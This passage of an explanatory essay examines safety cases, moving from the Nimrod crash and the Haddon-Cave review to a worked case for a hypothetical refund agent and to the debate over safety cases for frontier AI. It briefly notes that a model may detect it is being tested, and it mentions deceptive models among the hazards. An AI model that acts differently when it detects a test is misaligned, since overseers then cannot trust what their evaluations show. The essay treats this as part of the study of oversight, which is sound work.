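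In a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place in a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon". None of the aircrew or engineers at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. They could have corrected several of the errors that the Military Aviation Authority lists:

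| According to the safety case | In the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipes cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

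Simple arithmetic would have exposed the last error. If the figure applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks in a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 Nimrods in the air day and night. The figure may have applied to each coupling separately, which would make the gap smaller, but the Authority still considers it far too optimistic. Hashes and signatures can show that a record has been altered, but they would not have revealed any of the four errors.

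Haddon-Cave attributes the poor work to an assumption by everyone involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year. By the 3 ÷ n rule that applies to error-free hospital summaries, 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind can't rule out one every 100,000 hours, or one every ten years. The permanent refuelling equipment had been there for only about half of that time, so the relevant record was about 150,000 hours, which can't rule out a fire every five years. The wider record also included a fire that the crew of another Nimrod couldn't put out before they ditched it.

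BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it, so the response is fair about the source of the fuel, but it doesn't excuse the unfinished work on H73 or the non-existent fire suppression system.

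### What Haddon-Cave wanted to keep

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" but still considered the method "invaluable". He recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases instead of paying contractors, that the people who fly and maintain an aircraft have a major role, and that each aircraft have one concise case throughout its life. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", because someone who sets out to prove that an aircraft is safe will tend to find that it is. He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

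Under his six principles, the new documents should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He had seen diagrams of safety arguments that were yards long. These can help an engineer find a missing step, but they can also impress a reader who hasn't followed the argument.

The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009). It kept the name "safety case" because people knew it and a new one might confuse them. It also continued to rely on manufacturers for the initial design safety case. In response to the review, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). When the MAA External Audit Panel reviewed progress, it found that front-line staff were increasingly involved, but it did not examine in detail whether the documents had become shorter. The MAA later found that safety cases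 were still "all too often" just stores of evidence without a coherent argument. The reforms' effect on who was responsible is therefore clearer than their effect on the documents.

### Does checking drift towards paperwork?

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, had described the general problem 12 years before the review. His book *The Audit Society* describes how auditing has spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. Auditors can't watch most of this work, so they check the organisation's own controls and records. The organisation then has a reason to reshape its work around what produces a good record. For example, hospital staff who document every conversation about a patient's discharge might have less time for those conversations.

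The Nimrod fits this description well, and so does the earlier Ladbroke Grove rail crash. At the inquiry into the crash, a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. They asked whether a company was following its safety case, but seldom whether the safety case was any good. The auditors of the French implant maker likewise followed their procedure without testing an implant.

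But these cases are famous because they went wrong and were then investigated. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) acknowledges that critics made a similar objection to Power's book, which they said tended to "sample on the dependent variable", or choose cases for having the outcome it set out to explain. They also said that it concentrated on the UK and lacked a theory of the mechanism. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) offers such a theory and concludes that auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organisation's values and may even support them. Checking worked in the Gujarat pollution audits, where plants polluted less once the auditors had reason to be truthful. The drift that Power describes is a real risk, but the evidence doesn't establish how common it is.

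Defenders of safety cases reply that writing an argument down exposes its gaps. This partly happened at BAE, where someone had to mark H73 as open, but the people who could have acted on it either didn't read the reports or didn't want to act. In other places the writing hid a gap, because a reader who believed that the compartment had fire suppression had less reason to worry about a fire. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* reports a better experience from Joshua Clymer, who helped write an early framework for AI safety cases. He said that working on them made him think about failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use, though this is one researcher's account of his own thinking. The same article quotes *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which supports safety cases but concedes that there is "little empirical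 evidence" that they work.

The defenders' second argument, that records let investigators learn from failures, has much better support. With most of the wreckage gone, the accident investigators relied on photographs and recovered recording equipment. Haddon-Cave could show that H73 was open, and who had signed anyway, because the documents survived. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has since used his findings, listing the Nimrod shortcomings for its inspectors in its guide to safety cases. These lessons came too late for the crew, but the ministry could have learned earlier from the records of fuel leaks, which already existed when the contractors were writing the safety case.

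Buyers need documents to check for rare failures and to review past decisions, but they can check many other things directly. An engineer, for example, could have opened the Nimrod's compartment and looked for the fire suppression system. Some defenders of audit trails therefore go too far when they argue that nobody can check safety without documents. Records are most useful when they help an engineer decide which compartment to inspect.

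### A safety case for the refund agent

Suppose the Denver firm has to convince the home-goods chain that its agent can safely issue refunds. The firm claims that wrong refunds will cost the retailer no more than $100,000 in the next year. The claim applies only while the agent serves shoppers on the US website, pays about 40,000 refunds a year, and keeps the same base model, instructions and refund tool. The claim covers only money. The firm would need a separate case, with different evidence, to show that the agent gives safe advice about recalled heaters.

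The argument is that three limits keep the losses down. No order can get more than $200 back, fewer than 1% of refunds are wrong, and the payment system stops the agent once it has paid out $15,000 in a day, about twice the normal amount. The last limit is there for organised fraud, such as a trick that spreads on social media. In the worst case:

ordinary mistakes: 40,000 × 1% × $200 = $80,000

one day of organised fraud: $15,000

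total: $95,000

| Claim | Evidence from the audit trail | Fresh test | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order gets more than $200 back | The limit, who approved it, and every refund attempted | Try to get $201 back on one order, including in two parts | An order with $260 refunded |
| Fewer than 1% of refunds are wrong | The refunds this version paid, with their order numbers | Staff investigate 300 recent refunds chosen at random | Seven or more wrong refunds among the 300 |
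| The agent stops at $15,000 a day | The setting, and any earlier stops | Reach the limit on purpose, using test orders | Any payment after the limit |

The audit trail can show that someone set the limit to $200 in March. Assuming that the live payment system therefore applies the limit would repeat the mistake the Nimrod's contractors made about fire suppression, so a tester has to try it. The trail also can't show whether a refund was right. If a shopper said that a lamp arrived broken, for example, a member of staff has to look at the photograph or check whether the lamp came back. Real refunds are better for this check than invented conversations, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested.

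By the 3 ÷ n rule, a sample of 300 with no wrong refunds is just enough to support the 1% claim. If the sample contained one wrong refund, it would no longer support the claim, though it wouldn't disprove it either, and staff would have to check more refunds. Seven wrong refunds would be strong evidence that the claim is false, because if the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain seven or more only about 3% of the time. The firm should write down these thresholds before anyone looks at the refunds.

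The sum also assumes, without support, that there will be only one day of organised fraud. With two such days, the total is $110,000 and the claim fails. The firm could lower the daily limit to $10,000, which would allow for two such days, or make a weaker claim. It also has to fix the weakness before switching the agent back on. Slower fraud that stays below the daily limit would appear only in the sample, so staff need to repeat the check, perhaps every month. If the firm adopts a new version of the base model, the conditions no longer hold. The two tests of the payment system would still be useful, because the limits don't depend on the model, but staff would have to check new refunds.

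The whole case fits on two pages, and the people who handle complaints could read it and object. They might know, for instance, that shoppers often return a different lamp from the one they bought.

### Safety cases for the most capable models

Safety cases for the models behind such agents are harder to write. Buhl and colleagues proposed them in 2024 as a tool for both company policy and government regulation, and the UK's AI Security Institute began drafting examples. Many of the drafts contain an "inability" argument, that a model can't cause a certain kind of harm because it lacks the skill. Such an argument may not hold for the next model, because one model's failure on every hacking test is little evidence of what its successor can do six months later. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) organises the field's claims, arguments and evidence into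 types and templates. It notes that engineers traditionally argued about how parts fail, while AI researchers argue about behaviour and about abilities that emerge in training.

The most detailed criticism comes from safety engineering. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. In their view, most of these safety cases amount to a report that the developer tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. They write that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not because the aircraft didn't crash in a test. They also found a published example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks rests directly on test evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They warn that such work could become "paper safety",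 Haddon-Cave's term for the military's documents.

They propose starting before training. Developers would list the hazards, try to remove each one, reduce the risk from those they can't remove, and record who accepted the remaining risk. For weapons knowledge, a developer might first filter the training data, then train the model to refuse, then restrict who can use it. Their own example covers weapons and deceptive models, and groups the evidence by development, release and later monitoring. Audit trails would then matter more, because evidence about a decision made before training has to come from a record of it. But the proposal is still only an outline, and they concede that AI lacks the industry standards that engineers in other fields use to set safety requirements.

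Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that safety cases should be developers' main public document. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that people trying to show that a model is safe will think less clearly about whether it is, especially when the company would release it anyway. He prefers a risk report that collects the evidence on both sides, including incidents and interviews with staff, and is reviewed by outsiders with no financial interest. Although Anthropic wrote its August risk report itself, the report is a step in this direction because it lists weaknesses in the company's own argument.

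This is close to Haddon-Cave's reason for the name "risk case". Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of risk cases and point out that the Ministry of Defence rejected them. But the ministry's recorded objection was to the name, and it adopted most of the underlying principles. A commenter on Greenblatt's article made a better objection, that a different title won't make a company much more willing to write about extreme dangers. BAE's managers could also have hidden open hazards in a risk report.

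Greenblatt himself gives a stronger counterargument, about the burden of proof. If a developer must make a safety case and can't, the natural conclusion is that it should stop, whereas if it only has to report evidence of risk and there isn't much, it may seem free to go ahead, even if nobody looked very hard. He agrees that the burden should be on the developer, but expects that developers would write bad safety cases and carry on. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), he suggests that a serious case might have to show that a company's chance of ever causing an existential catastrophe is below 0.25%. He thinks companies are unlikely to manage this if very powerful systems arrive within about four years, and that failing to do so is unlikely to make them slow down.

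Developers could give both sides some of what they want by publishing a risk report that contains a safety case for reviewers to challenge, an approach Greenblatt considers plausible. The reviewers would need access to the evidence and enough independence to say that the case fails. QinetiQ was given the job of reviewing the Nimrod safety case.

Researchers also disagree about how much can be shown now. Clymer thinks that developers could already write comprehensive safety cases, but that publishing them takes more work than it is worth. He doesn't expect high assurance within five years that AI far more capable than people won't cause extinction. An anonymous expert quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* suggests that a case may be easier to make for the system around a model than for the model itself. For example, a tester can check the refund agent's $200 limit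 in an afternoon, but a developer whose model answers questions about viruses has no equivalent limit on what a user does with the answer.
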